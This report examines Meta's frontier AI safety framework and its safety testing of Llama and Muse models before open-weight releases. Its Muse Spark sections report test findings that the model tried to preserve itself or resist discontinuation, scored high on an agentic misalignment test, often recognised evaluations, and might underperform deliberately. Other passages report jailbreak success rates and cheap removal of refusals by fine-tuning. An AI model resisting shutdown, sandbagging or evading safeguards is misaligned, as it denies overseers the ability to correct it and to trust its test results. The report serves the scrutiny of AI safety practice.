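Under v2, the model is provisionally rated high risk after the simple challenges, and the harder tests confirm the rating. Meta then adds safeguards and tests them against skilled attackers who have API access. It can count rate limits, identity checks and abuse monitoring as safeguards because it controls them on its own service. If the tests show the risk has fallen to moderate, Meta can deploy the model. The outcome is probably the same as in 2025, but Meta needs more evidence and has to publish a report.

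The 2025 and 2026 versions differ more if Meta wants to release a model's weights. In 2025, Meta hadn't promised to fine-tune the model for harmful ability, so on a loose reading of the framework it could have cited the model's trained refusals and called the remaining risk moderate.

Under v2, Meta first trains the model further on offensive cyber tasks. Suppose the model then completes four network attacks instead of one. To release the weights, Meta needs a safeguard that reduces the risk to moderate even when attackers can retrain the model. Rate limits and identity checks don't apply to downloaded copies. If a few days of training also remove the model's refusals, Meta has no safeguard left to validate and must keep the weights private. It could still run the hosted service, or train a version with less cyber ability and test that.

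Read strictly, the version with the softer label more clearly rules out open weights. But Meta still has discretion. It may consider an attacker's costs and access to computing power, and a very large model is expensive to retrain. Its executives could therefore conclude that few of the relevant attackers would manage to remove the model's refusals. That would overlook the possibility that one capable group removes them and shares the modified model.

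The type of release can change the rating of a slightly weaker model. If the model scored 70% on the simple challenges with tools and 82% after domain-specific training, Meta could host it without further testing for network attacks or software exploits, but would have to run the harder tests before publishing the weights.

### Which models the framework covers

In v2, Meta applies the term "Frontier AI" to a new or substantially modified general-purpose model that meets either of two criteria. The first is that the model is reasonably likely to be more capable in any of the risk areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models. The second is that it is likely to equal a model that Meta previously found could substantially contribute to a threat scenario without safeguards.

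The 2025 definition covered only models more advanced than any existing model, so Meta could have released its most dangerous model yet without applying the framework if a rival had a better one. The new definition closes this gap, which is particularly important for open-weight models because they have often trailed the best closed ones.

The other criterion is training with at least 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses 42 billion at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). By this rule, a model with 42 billion active parameters would have to train on about 400 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, not counting reinforcement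 learning. A capable open-weight model could easily fall short of that, so Meta will often have to rely on the comparison of capabilities.

### Who decides, and what Meta publishes

The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk now have the responsibilities that Meta gave to an unnamed leadership team in 2025. They assign the risk threshold based on tests of the model before safeguards are added. Meta writes in one part of the framework that either of them can approve a deployment, and in another that the Chief AI Officer must approve it. The Director carries out the risk assessment and reports to the Chief AI Officer, who can approve the release.

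Employees can report violations confidentially or anonymously, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. Their reports ultimately go to the same two executives and to an internal governance team. The board of directors oversees compliance. Outside experts can advise but still cannot block a release.

Meta also promises a preparedness report for each frontier release, whether open or closed. In each report, Meta will explain the risk ratings, describe how testers drew out the model's abilities, and disclose known problems that could make the results misleading. It may withhold trade secrets and other sensitive information, but will give its reasons where it can do so safely. It will update the report if it moves a model from a closed deployment to an open release.

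That update is necessary because a conclusion about a closed model may depend on safeguards that Meta can't maintain once it releases the weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, concluded that "layered mitigations and deployment safeguards" had reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels for release in the company's assistant, Meta AI. The later *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covered an updated model that outside developers could also use through an API, with the ability to call other software. Users don't get the weights through either the assistant or the API.

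Meta promises to publish a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", but not necessarily before the release. In October 2026 it made its Muse Wonder model available through an API and said in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) that a full report with additional safety evaluations would follow soon. Such a delay matters more for open weights, because people would have downloaded them before the report came out.

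### A new name in October

In the same Muse Wonder announcement, Meta said that it trains, evaluates and releases its most capable models in line with its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Mint (2026), an Indian business newspaper, also used this name when it reported the release of Muse Spark Open on 15 October. It is unclear whether this is a third version or v2 with a new title. Meta also renamed the framework between the first version and v2, but it published a change log and promised in v2 to record and justify later changes in that log. Neither the announcement nor Mint's report explains how the framework differs from v2 or what it requires for open weights.

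Mint reports that, according to Meta, Muse Spark Open received extra safety training because people can modify open-weight models, and that it passed release criteria derived from the framework. The extra training is consistent with v2, which considers attackers who can retrain a model, but it would count as a sufficient safeguard for a high-risk model only if it still worked after such retraining. The mention of derived criteria suggests that Meta uses more specific rules for open releases than those in v2. Outsiders would need to see these rules and the test results to judge how strict the rules are.

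## How did Meta apply safety policies to the Llama models?

Meta released four generations of Llama models between February 2023 and April 2025, and only the last, Llama 4, came out after its Frontier AI Framework. From the second generation on, Meta tested whether its models could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It published the most evidence for Llama 3.1, in July 2024, before it had a framework, and much less for Llama 4.

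### LLaMA: research access and a leak

Meta announced the first Llama model, then spelled LLaMA, in February 2023 and let only approved researchers download the weights. Within days, someone put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, so people could get it without Meta's approval.

On 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They argued that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread and appeared not to have carried out any meaningful risk assessment (U.S. Senate, 2023). Apart from measurements of bias, they found few details of testing in the research paper or the model card, a short document describing a model's design, uses and tests. They also said that, when asked for a note in which the sender poses as someone's son and asks for money, LLaMA wrote it and ChatGPT refused.

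The senators relied on public documents, so they couldn't rule out that Meta had done a private assessment. They also accepted that full access to a model allows research that closed systems make harder. But they asked Meta whether it had any policy on when a model should not be public, and why it hadn't offered researchers an API instead. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, according to VentureBeat, but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an approach based on open science. Meta published its framework, which set conditions for withholding a model, 20 months after the letter.

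### Llama 2: weapons tests without details

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence. In the accompanying paper, *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reported red teaming by employees, contract workers and outside vendors, including tests of whether the models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It said only that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". It didn't describe the tasks or compare people using the model with people who didn't have it.

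Meta was more precise about red teaming in general. It counted how many prompts each tester could find per hour that made the model break its content rules. For the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. This is a useful measure of how well a model resists people who can only prompt it, but people who download the weights can also modify the model. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) notes that researchers later removed Llama 2's safety guardrails for $200. If Meta responded to the weapons findings by training the model to refuse such requests, that protection wouldn't have lasted long against someone determined to misuse the model.

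### The Llama 3.1 uplift studies

Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024. Their model card described an uplift test with outside experts on chemical, biological and similar weapons but gave no result. Meta disclosed much more three months later, when it released Llama 3.1. The largest version had 405 billion parameters, and Meta called it the first open-source model at the frontier. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains two uplift studies with human participants, one on cyberattacks and one on chemical and biological weapons.

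For the cyber study, Meta recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff, half of them experienced in offensive security and half novices. They first attempted a simulated hacking challenge with internet access but no language model, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and the 405B model. Meta found that neither experts nor novices completed significantly more phases of the attack when they had the model.

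Because people had already practised on one challenge before they got the model, this design could make the model look more helpful than it was. If the second challenge happened to be harder, the model would look less helpful. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper from Meta's security team, acknowledges that success rates varied so much between people, with so many possible confounding factors, that the study could detect only large effects. It also mentions "marginal benefits for novices".

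Suppose that 9 of the 31 novices could complete some phase of an attack without the model. If the two stages are treated as separate groups, roughly 17 would have to complete it with the model for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a standard test. A rise from 9 to 14 would be an increase of more than 50%, but it would still not be statistically significant.

The chemical and biological study had a separate control group. Teams of two spent six hours writing a plan for a fictitious attack, covering how to acquire, produce, weaponise and deliver an agent. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams could use the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3 with web search, tools for running code, and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Experts scored the plans on criteria such as scientific accuracy,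 detail and likelihood of success, using a structured process to reduce bias and disagreement.

Meta found no significant uplift overall or in separate analyses of the 70B and 405B models and of chemical and biological scenarios. It concluded there was a "low risk" that releasing the models would increase the danger of chemical or biological attacks.

Parts of this study were quite demanding. Meta tested the model with tools that a serious misuser would probably add, and the control teams had no language model. This baseline was stricter than the one in Meta's 2025 framework, which included existing AI models.

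But Meta didn't report how many teams took part or how far apart the groups' scores were. It said it used a power analysis, which estimates how many participants a study needs, to check that the sample was large enough. Without the numbers, outsiders can't tell how much uplift the study could have missed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of this research, reports that a similar exercise by the RAND Corporation had 45 participants and one by OpenAI had 100, and calls the methods of such studies "nascent".

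The review also points out that an attack requires more than access to biological knowledge. Even if Llama had improved the plans, that wouldn't have shown that anyone could carry them out. And a model that adds nothing to a six-hour planning exercise might still help someone work out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing. Meta's framework later included a scenario about this kind of practical laboratory work, which the 2024 study didn't test.

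### Which version Meta tested

Wan and colleagues also tested what Llama 3.1 405B could do in cyberattacks without relying on a human attacker. They listed the limits of each test:

| Test | Result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing: the model tries to talk people into compromising their security | Human graders gave it 2.62 out of 5 for persuasion, against 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo and 1.53 for the open model Mixtral 8x22B | Language models played the victims |
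| Autonomous attack: the model attempts a ransomware attack on a vulnerable computer | It found open ports and network services but never gained access in 23 runs | No fine-tuning and no more complex tools or agent designs |
| Software flaws: the model finds and exploits weaknesses in programs | It beat GPT-4 Turbo by 23% | The programs were toy-sized |

Wan and colleagues concluded from the phishing test that Llama was unlikely to pose a greater risk than models already available. Meta built a later version of this comparison with rivals' models into its 2025 framework.

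The Center for AI Policy objected that Meta seemed to have tested only the safest version of Llama 3.1, the one it had trained to avoid dangerous behaviour, and called this "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". The objection is wrong about the phishing test, for which Wan and colleagues used "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3 so that safety training wouldn't hide what the models could do.

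The objection is stronger for biological weapons. Meta didn't report using a helpful-only model in the chemical and biological study. If the teams used the ordinary version and it refused some of their questions, the study partly measured the model's refusals, which people seeking to misuse it can remove. Meta also didn't report a worst-case fine-tuning test on biological or hacking data, and Wan and colleagues list the lack of fine-tuning as a limitation of their autonomous attack test.

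Meta took these results as grounds for release. The company wrote in *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in either area. It hadn't said in advance how much uplift would be meaningful, or what result would have led it to keep the weights private.

### Zuckerberg's case for open models

On the day Meta released Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg published a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, arguing that open models would be safer than the alternatives. He divided the dangers into unintentional and intentional harm.

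Unintentional harm includes bad medical advice and, more speculatively, an AI system pursuing its goals at people's expense. Zuckerberg argued that open models should cause less of this harm because many people can examine them, as has often been true of open-source software. The comparison is only partly convincing, because nobody can find mistakes by reading a model's weights the way a programmer can by reading source code. Outsiders' tests can still help the developer improve the next model.

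Zuckerberg distinguished intentional harm by small groups from intentional harm by powerful states. He thought that if AI was widely available, larger institutions with more computing power could keep the small groups in check. This is plausible for cyberattacks, since a large company can use the same model to find and fix its own weaknesses, but less so for biological weapons, because even a government with far more computing power than the attacker still has to detect an outbreak, make vaccines and distribute them.

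Zuckerberg argued that keeping models closed wouldn't keep them from states such as China, because spies could steal the weights. Even if that is right, theft would give a model to one government, while publishing it also gives it to small groups that could never have stolen it.

He also wrote that the starting point should be whether a model enables more harm than information people can quickly find with a search engine. Meta's uplift studies used nearly the same baseline, so his argument about misuse depended heavily on their results.

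Zuckerberg later qualified his position, writing in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025). In an August 2026 essay, he again argued for open source and broad distribution, according to Fortune (2026).

### Llama 3.2: reusing earlier results

In September 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2, which included two small text models and two larger models that could interpret images. Meta didn't repeat the uplift studies. In the model card for the small models, it reasoned that they were less capable than Llama 3.1, so the earlier results applied to them. For the image models, it ran additional targeted tests and judged that the ability to interpret images was unlikely to have increased their scientific capabilities.

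Reusing results this way is reasonable when the new model is clearly weaker, but it carries over the faults of the original studies, including the doubt about which version the participants used.

### Llama 4: a framework but few results

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, two months after publishing its framework. The main public record of their safety tests is Meta's model card *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, which covers both models. The OSAI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, found no research paper for Llama 4.

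The cyber tests in the card resemble the method in the framework. Meta identified the capabilities a model would need to automate attacks or make human attackers faster and more skilled. It then developed challenges to test Llama 4 and comparable models for those capabilities. It concluded that the Llama 4 models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". It didn't publish scores, describe the challenges or name the other models.

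Meta disclosed even less about chemical and biological weapons. It wrote that it had used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to assess whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help people plan or carry out attacks. It didn't give the result, so readers have to infer from the release that Meta considered the risk acceptable.

In the card's account of critical risks, Meta didn't say which of the framework's risk thresholds it had assigned to Llama 4. If Meta considered the framework applicable, it presumably rated the models moderate, because it released them. But the glossary limited the framework to models that exceeded the most advanced ones, and Meta's unannounced edit on this point is dated 28 March, eight days before the release. The timing may be a coincidence, but Meta may have decided that Llama 4 fell outside the framework. The card's benchmark tables don't settle this, because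 they compare Llama 4 only with earlier Llama models.

The *Meta Transparency Report*, by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reached a similar view of the evidence. It gave Meta a point for disclosing risk thresholds, based on the framework, but no points for publishing the results of risk tests, naming outside evaluators or showing how well the safeguards worked. Outsiders therefore know what Meta's thresholds were but can't check whether Llama 4 stayed below them.

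In the card, Meta also doesn't mention testing versions of Llama 4 fine-tuned for harm. It may have run such tests without reporting them, and the framework didn't explicitly require them. They would have been especially relevant because Meta released a pretrained version of each model, which developers could adapt for their own purposes, alongside one that had gone through safety training to act as an assistant. Someone who wanted a Llama 4 without refusals could start from the pretrained version instead of trying to remove refusals from the assistant.

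Meta put "great emphasis" on making the assistant version refuse fewer harmless requests, and it aimed to remove preachy language. These changes make a model more useful and needn't make it more dangerous, but Meta gave no figures on how they affected answers to dangerous requests.

### What changed between releases, and what didn't

For the first LLaMA, Meta relied on controlling who could download the model. By the time it released Llama 3.1, Meta was testing the model in human studies and simulated attacks. It was also publishing filters, such as Llama Guard, for other developers to use with the model. Meta recommended these filters again for Llama 4.

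Meta published safety test results for Llama 3.1 but had no thresholds to compare them with. It had thresholds by the time of Llama 4, but published almost no results for that model.

Meta's decisions about release changed the least, and it published the weights of the main models in every generation. The clearest exception is a 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta delayed in July 2023 because it hadn't had time to red-team it sufficiently. Meta released the larger 70-billion-parameter version at the same time.

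The Llama models may have been too weak to cause a catastrophe, and Llama 3.1's failed autonomous attacks support that view, so this record doesn't show that Meta ignored its tests. But none of these releases shows what Meta would do if it wanted to publish a model that it had found dangerous in its own tests.

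## Why did Meta keep its best models closed, and how did it return to releasing weights?

After Llama 4, Meta stopped publishing the weights of its most capable models. It released its next flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026, followed in July by Muse Spark 1.1, which was also closed. Meta resumed publishing weights with a small model in August and a large one in October, but kept its strongest model closed. The table gives Meta's own assessments under its framework.

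| Model | Release in 2026 | Access | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Closed: Meta AI assistant | High for chemical and biological, moderate or lower for cyber and loss of control | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | Closed: Meta AI and API | High for chemical and biological, high not ruled out for cyber, moderate or lower for loss of control | Moderate or lower |
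| Muse Glimmer | August | Open weights | Moderate or lower in all three areas, two of them by inference | No separate rating |
| Muse Wonder | October | Closed: API and Muse Code, a coding product | High not ruled out for chemical and biological | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark Open | October | Open weights | Not given in the launch post | Met the framework's thresholds for release |

Meta's decision to release Muse Spark Open is the hardest of these decisions to explain. The model is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, and Meta had released the previous version, 1.1, only behind safeguards that it runs on its own service.

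### The letter of July 2025

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence as broadly as possible. He also expected "novel safety concerns", so the company would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. He didn't name any capability that would keep a model closed, or mention the framework Meta had published six months earlier to settle such questions. Nolan took the letter as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases.

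The letter can't have been a response to worrying test results from the Muse models. Meta said in October 2026 that its AI overhaul had started fourteen months earlier, which was shortly after the letter.

When Meta released Muse Spark in April, Fortune (2026) described it as mainly an in-house tool for now. Osmani, a software developer who regretted the closed release, noted that Meta hoped to open-source future versions if appropriate.

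### What Meta found in Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch. It rated the model's chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards. Meta's testers had assessed general scientific skills, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed, and abilities closer to weapons work.

On the general skills, Muse Spark was about as good as its closed rivals. It scored 49.7% on VCT, a test of practical virology problems, against 49.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 46.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was weaker with biological design tools, where it scored 46.2% and both rivals scored above 58%. Meta concluded that it couldn't rule out the model contributing materially to its threat scenarios, which is enough for a high rating, but it didn't claim that such results showed anyone could make a weapon.

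The more direct tests covered bottlenecks, the steps that would normally stop or slow an attacker. Meta compared Muse Spark with three open models that it didn't name. Muse Spark beat the strongest open model on chemical threats (66.7 to 53.3), trailed it on biological threats (50.0 to 56.3) and tied it on operational execution (92.0 each). So by Meta's own measure, people could already download a model nearly as capable as the one it had rated high. That didn't lower the rating, because the 2026 framework compares threats with a world without general-purpose AI.

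To bring the risk down to moderate, Meta combined refusals with systems that detect persistent misuse and monitor users' behaviour over long periods. Only refusals trained into the model could be part of a downloaded copy. Muse Spark's refusal score on BioTIER was 98.0%, against 75.4% for GPT-5.4, but Meta tested the deployed system, not the model alone.

Meta rated cyber risk moderate or lower, mainly because the model was far from automating the attacks described in the framework. On a single attempt, it solved 65.4% of the hacking exercises in Cybench, compared with 93.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Meta's model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a harder test.

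Loss of control got the same rating. The model struggled to pursue a hidden aim without doing its main task noticeably worse, so Meta thought it unlikely to evade monitoring. But in some of Meta's controlled tests, the model tried to preserve itself or resist being discontinued. It also scored 47.7% on Agentic Misalignment, a test where lower is better and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. The framework's illustrative limit for that test is 50%. Meta published the limit the day before it launched the model, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose the figure before or after seeing the result.

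Muse Spark was also easier to manipulate than some rivals. An automated attacker that adapted its approach over several turns got the model to break Meta's content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Outside testers found a few other ways around its refusals, and Meta patched most of them in Meta AI before launch.

Muse Spark complied with 26.0% of requests in AgentHarm, a test of whether models will carry out harmful tasks with tools, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.4. Meta treated this result as a baseline for later products, because its assistant didn't yet let users connect the tools these attacks need. But people who download a model can connect any tools they like. They can also build their own versions of features such as Muse Spark Contemplating, a mode with several cooperating agents and longer reasoning, for which Meta published an additional safety report.

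### Apollo Research and evaluation awareness

Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any other model it had tested. Testers can often detect this recognition, called evaluation awareness, from remarks in the model's reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or perform worse than it could.

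Meta examined 20 evaluations and found evidence that the model's awareness of being tested had affected its behaviour in three of them. According to Meta, none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch decision. They mostly used publicly available materials, which may have made them easier to recognise. On Meta's internal tests of dangerous capabilities, the model almost never mentioned being tested.

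This finding casts little doubt on the high rating for chemical and biological risk, since a model that deliberately underperformed would have looked safer than it was. It matters more for the moderate ratings, which underperformance could have made too low. Meta did not see sufficient evidence of deliberate underperformance, but it acknowledged that behavioural tests can't rule it out if a model is sophisticated enough to make its results look credible.

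### Muse Spark 1.1: more capable and more widely available

Version 1.1, which Meta also offered through an API, was much better at hacking exercises, and Meta could no longer rule out a high rating for cyber risk. Meta went further in one passage of its evaluation report, writing that the model had demonstrated capabilities at that level.

Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of Cybench on a single attempt, up from 65.4%, but did poorly on two harder tests. It scored 0.5% on CyScenarioBench and 0.8% on ExploitGym, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 26.0% and 14.8%. Under the framework, Meta could have cited these low scores to call the risk moderate. To its credit, it required extra safeguards instead.

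The chemical and biological rating stayed high. Meta found no new kinds of danger, but the model improved on several tests, including one on evading biosecurity screening, where its score rose from 54.1 to 63.2.

Depending on the test, Meta used up to three configurations: the model without system safeguards, the deployed system, and a helpful-only version that had never learned to refuse. The helpful-only version gives a fair idea of what people could get from the model by removing its refusals. It doesn't show what they could get by also training it on material such as virology papers or records of successful cyberattacks. Leaving out that training is reasonable when the model is hosted and customers can't retrain it.

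Muse Spark 1.1 resisted manipulation much better than the original. In the same test, attacks on its content rules succeeded only 0.5% of the time, compared with 25.2% for the original in the July report. The April report had put the original at 44.6%, so Meta had probably changed the method. Meta ran the attacks without system safeguards, so the resistance came from the model itself. A downloaded copy would have it too, at least until someone retrained the model.

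Meta again added mechanisms outside the model to deter persistent misuse and to assess long-term patterns in what users did, this time adapted to the API. It credited the whole set of safeguards with reducing the risk to moderate and didn't say whether refusals alone would have been enough. It kept some safeguards secret to avoid weakening them.

### Muse Glimmer: outside the framework

On 10 August 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. Meta distilled it from the larger Muse Spark, training it to reproduce much of what Muse Spark does. A compressed copy takes up less than 20 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop or a single consumer graphics card.

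*Optime 30B*, by the Hugging Face user arpecious, reproduces Meta's model card for Glimmer. According to this copy, Meta considered Glimmer too weak to count as "Frontier AI" under its framework because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed the risks anyway as a precaution. It tested Glimmer's chemical and biological abilities but inferred its cyber and loss-of-control ratings from those of the original Muse Spark.

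The next table combines the percentage scores from Meta's three documents. The tests cover scientific knowledge and practical laboratory problems. Glimmer's model card includes Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, for comparison.

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 54.4 | 53.2 | 41.5 | 58.9 |
| HPCT | 55.7 | 61.9 | 52.3 | 59.6 |
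| VCT | 49.7 | 52.0 | 37.0 | 48.0 |
| WMDP, biology | 88.4 | 89.0 | 86.5 | 89.1 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 85.6 | 87.0 | 75.2 | 84.2 |
| ProtocolQA | 87.3 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 81.9 |

Glimmer scores below Muse Spark on all six tests, which supports Meta's decision to treat it as less dangerous. The gap is wide on VCT but only about three points on HPCT and two on the biology part of WMDP. Meta also ran its bottleneck tests on Glimmer and reported a rating of moderate or lower, but the card doesn't give the scores.

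Meta also argued that Glimmer was about as capable as other models of its size and weaker than larger open ones, so it was "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release". This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. Given Kimi K3, the argument is quite strong for Glimmer. But Kimi K3 also beats Muse Spark on three of the six tests, which is awkward because Meta had rated Muse Spark high.

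The inferred cyber rating for Glimmer is less well supported. Meta rated Muse Spark moderate mainly because the model lacked cyber skill, and a less capable model should lack it too. But Meta also counted its monitoring of cyber misuse as a control, and nobody monitors a private copy of Glimmer.

The card doesn't mention a worst-case fine-tuning test. The framework requires one for open releases of frontier models, but Glimmer didn't meet that definition. The exemption is unfortunate because Glimmer, though less dangerous to begin with than a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, is far cheaper to retrain, so many more people can do it.

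### One model to sell and one to download

When Meta released Glimmer, it promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026) reported. It took more than nine weeks. Meta didn't explain the delay in its launch post, but it had given the open version additional safety training, which may account for some of the extra time.

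When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it already had something better to sell. The first news reports on Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, had come out shortly before. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Wonder Full 56 on its index of general ability, two points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Muse Wonder scored 52 and costs developers the same as Claude Opus 5.5. Wonder Full has no public API, so only Muse Code subscribers can use it.

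Meta's risk assessment of Muse Wonder resembles the earlier ones. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta couldn't rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, but judged the risk moderate or lower with them. The article doesn't mention a similar finding for cyber risk, although that concern had already come up with Muse Spark 1.1.

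Muse Spark Open is also close to Meta's newer closed models. According to PyTorch, it has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3. A base model comes from the first and most expensive stage of training, so some of the difference between the two models is due to later training, which outsiders with enough money and skill can attempt themselves.

### On what evidence could Meta publish the weights?

At launch, Meta wrote that it had evaluated Muse Spark Open against its framework and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It said the results showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". Meta put detailed results in a model card on Hugging Face and promised a full evaluation report soon, so the weights were available before the full report. Neither the launch post nor the PyTorch article gives a rating for the model without safeguards or mentions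 testing it after further training.

Under the April framework, Meta could have justified the release by showing that the model posed only moderate risk even after worst-case fine-tuning. That would be surprising unless 1.2 was less capable than 1.1 or Meta had removed some of its dangerous knowledge. A moderate rating is more plausible for cyber risk, where the high rating was precautionary and the model did badly on realistic tasks. But Meta had twice rated Muse Spark high for chemical and biological risk. Safety training alone probably wouldn't lower that risk after fine-tuning, because it usually teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge without removing it.

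Releasing the weights could also be justified if the model's refusals survived retraining, but the public descriptions don't claim that they do. PyTorch says the extra training is meant to make the model harder to misuse "without system guardrails". This addresses the loss of Meta's filters and monitoring, and it may work well against people who only type requests into the model. Muse Spark 1.1 had already resisted such attacks without those guardrails.

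Meta might instead have decided that few attackers could afford to retrain such a large model. Its 816 billion parameters take up about 1.6 terabytes at the usual two bytes each, and training requires additional memory. But Meta promotes the model as runnable at home on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory, which would just fit a copy compressed to one byte per parameter. Retraining takes much more equipment, though people can rent it.

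The last possibility is that Meta compared the model with open weights that already existed. Its own tests would have supported a release on that basis, because Kimi K3 and the unnamed open model came close to Muse Spark. The April framework mostly rules out that baseline, but Meta may have changed the rules when it renamed the framework.

Meta's emphasis on extra training and strong safeguards suggests that it relied at least partly on refusals. If so, the most important information is the model's refusal scores before and after determined fine-tuning, and how much computing power and what data Meta used for it. The model's scores on the bottleneck tests after the same fine-tuning would show whether the refusals mattered.

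### What Meta said about its reasons

Meta has said little about why it kept particular models closed. In the Muse Spark report, it explained why the model was safe enough for the Meta AI assistant, but not why it chose that form of release. The closest thing to a general explanation comes from Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026), he said Meta generally doesn't open-source its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance.

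TechCentral.ie reported the remark second-hand, crediting Bloomberg for the interview and Business AM for the text, and paraphrased Wang without quoting him. The article also wrongly describes the work with Apple as an optimisation of Glimmer, when Meta's own post is about Muse Spark Open, and wrongly says that Meta had published no performance data for Muse Wonder, when Meta had published a chart comparing it with rivals. Even if accurate, the paraphrase does not tie the policy to the biological findings, because "security" could refer to biological weapons, cyberattacks or the protection of Meta's technology.

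Zuckerberg has been open about the mixed approach, saying in a podcast interview, "It's not that everything we do is open source either" (The Next Web, *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*). He also criticised other companies for training more advanced models and not releasing them. He was objecting to models that nobody outside can use, and customers can at least pay for Muse Wonder, though TechCentral.ie sees a conflict between his criticism and Meta's closed models.

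Meta gave broad reasons for releasing weights again: sharing the benefits of AI, helping safety research and letting people run models where they choose. It also wrote in the launch post for Muse Spark Open that "we want everyone to have access to the best models", although Muse Wonder is an exception.

### Danger, money and rivals

Under the April framework, the biological findings would have been enough reason to keep Muse Spark and version 1.1 closed, but they may not have been Meta's actual reason. Zuckerberg had signalled the move to closed models before Meta built them, and the company later released the weights of a model closely related to 1.1 without first fully explaining what had changed.

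Commercial motives fit the whole sequence more easily. Each time, Meta has kept its strongest model for its own products and paying customers, and has given away either a much smaller model or one it had already surpassed. *Life After Llama* connected the closed Muse Spark with Meta's product ambitions. Fortune (2026) noted in August that the Llama models had given Meta influence over the wider industry while rivals earned more by selling access to their models. The new arrangement lets Meta seek both influence and revenue. Advertising income also makes it easier for Meta to give models away, because it can subsidise the cost of building and running them, as *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out.

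This is an inference, and a safety-minded company might behave in much the same way. The newest model is usually the most dangerous and least understood, and either is a reason to wait before releasing its weights. Osmani thought competitive, safety and regulatory pressures all pushed Meta towards caution.

Llama 4's poor reception better explains why Meta rebuilt its AI work than why it kept later models closed. Critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained answers to benchmark questions. Fortune recounted in April that Meta later admitted boosting some benchmark scores with specialised versions it never released. *Life After Llama* describes how Meta then reorganised its laboratories, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Wang from it. The new team had less reason to continue the Llama strategy, but Llama 4's disappointing results alone didn't require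 Meta to close its next model, and Meta released open weights sixteen months later.

Competition from China is a better explanation for the return. Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable *US* open-weight model, and Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026) presents it as a response to Chinese developers' progress. According to TechCentral.ie, Wang expects open models to dominate the field and wants their development to stay centred in the United States. He also expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes that, which suggests he cares more about whose models others build on than about keeping the technology from rivals. Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version of its Most Powerful AI* offers a less flattering guess, that Meta's earlier strategy wasn't working and it needed to stay relevant.

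Meta's next decision about Muse Wonder could help distinguish between these motives. Once Meta has a stronger model to sell, it will have less commercial reason to keep Wonder's weights private, but the biological risk that Meta couldn't rule out will remain.

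## How can a framework handle a release that cannot be undone?

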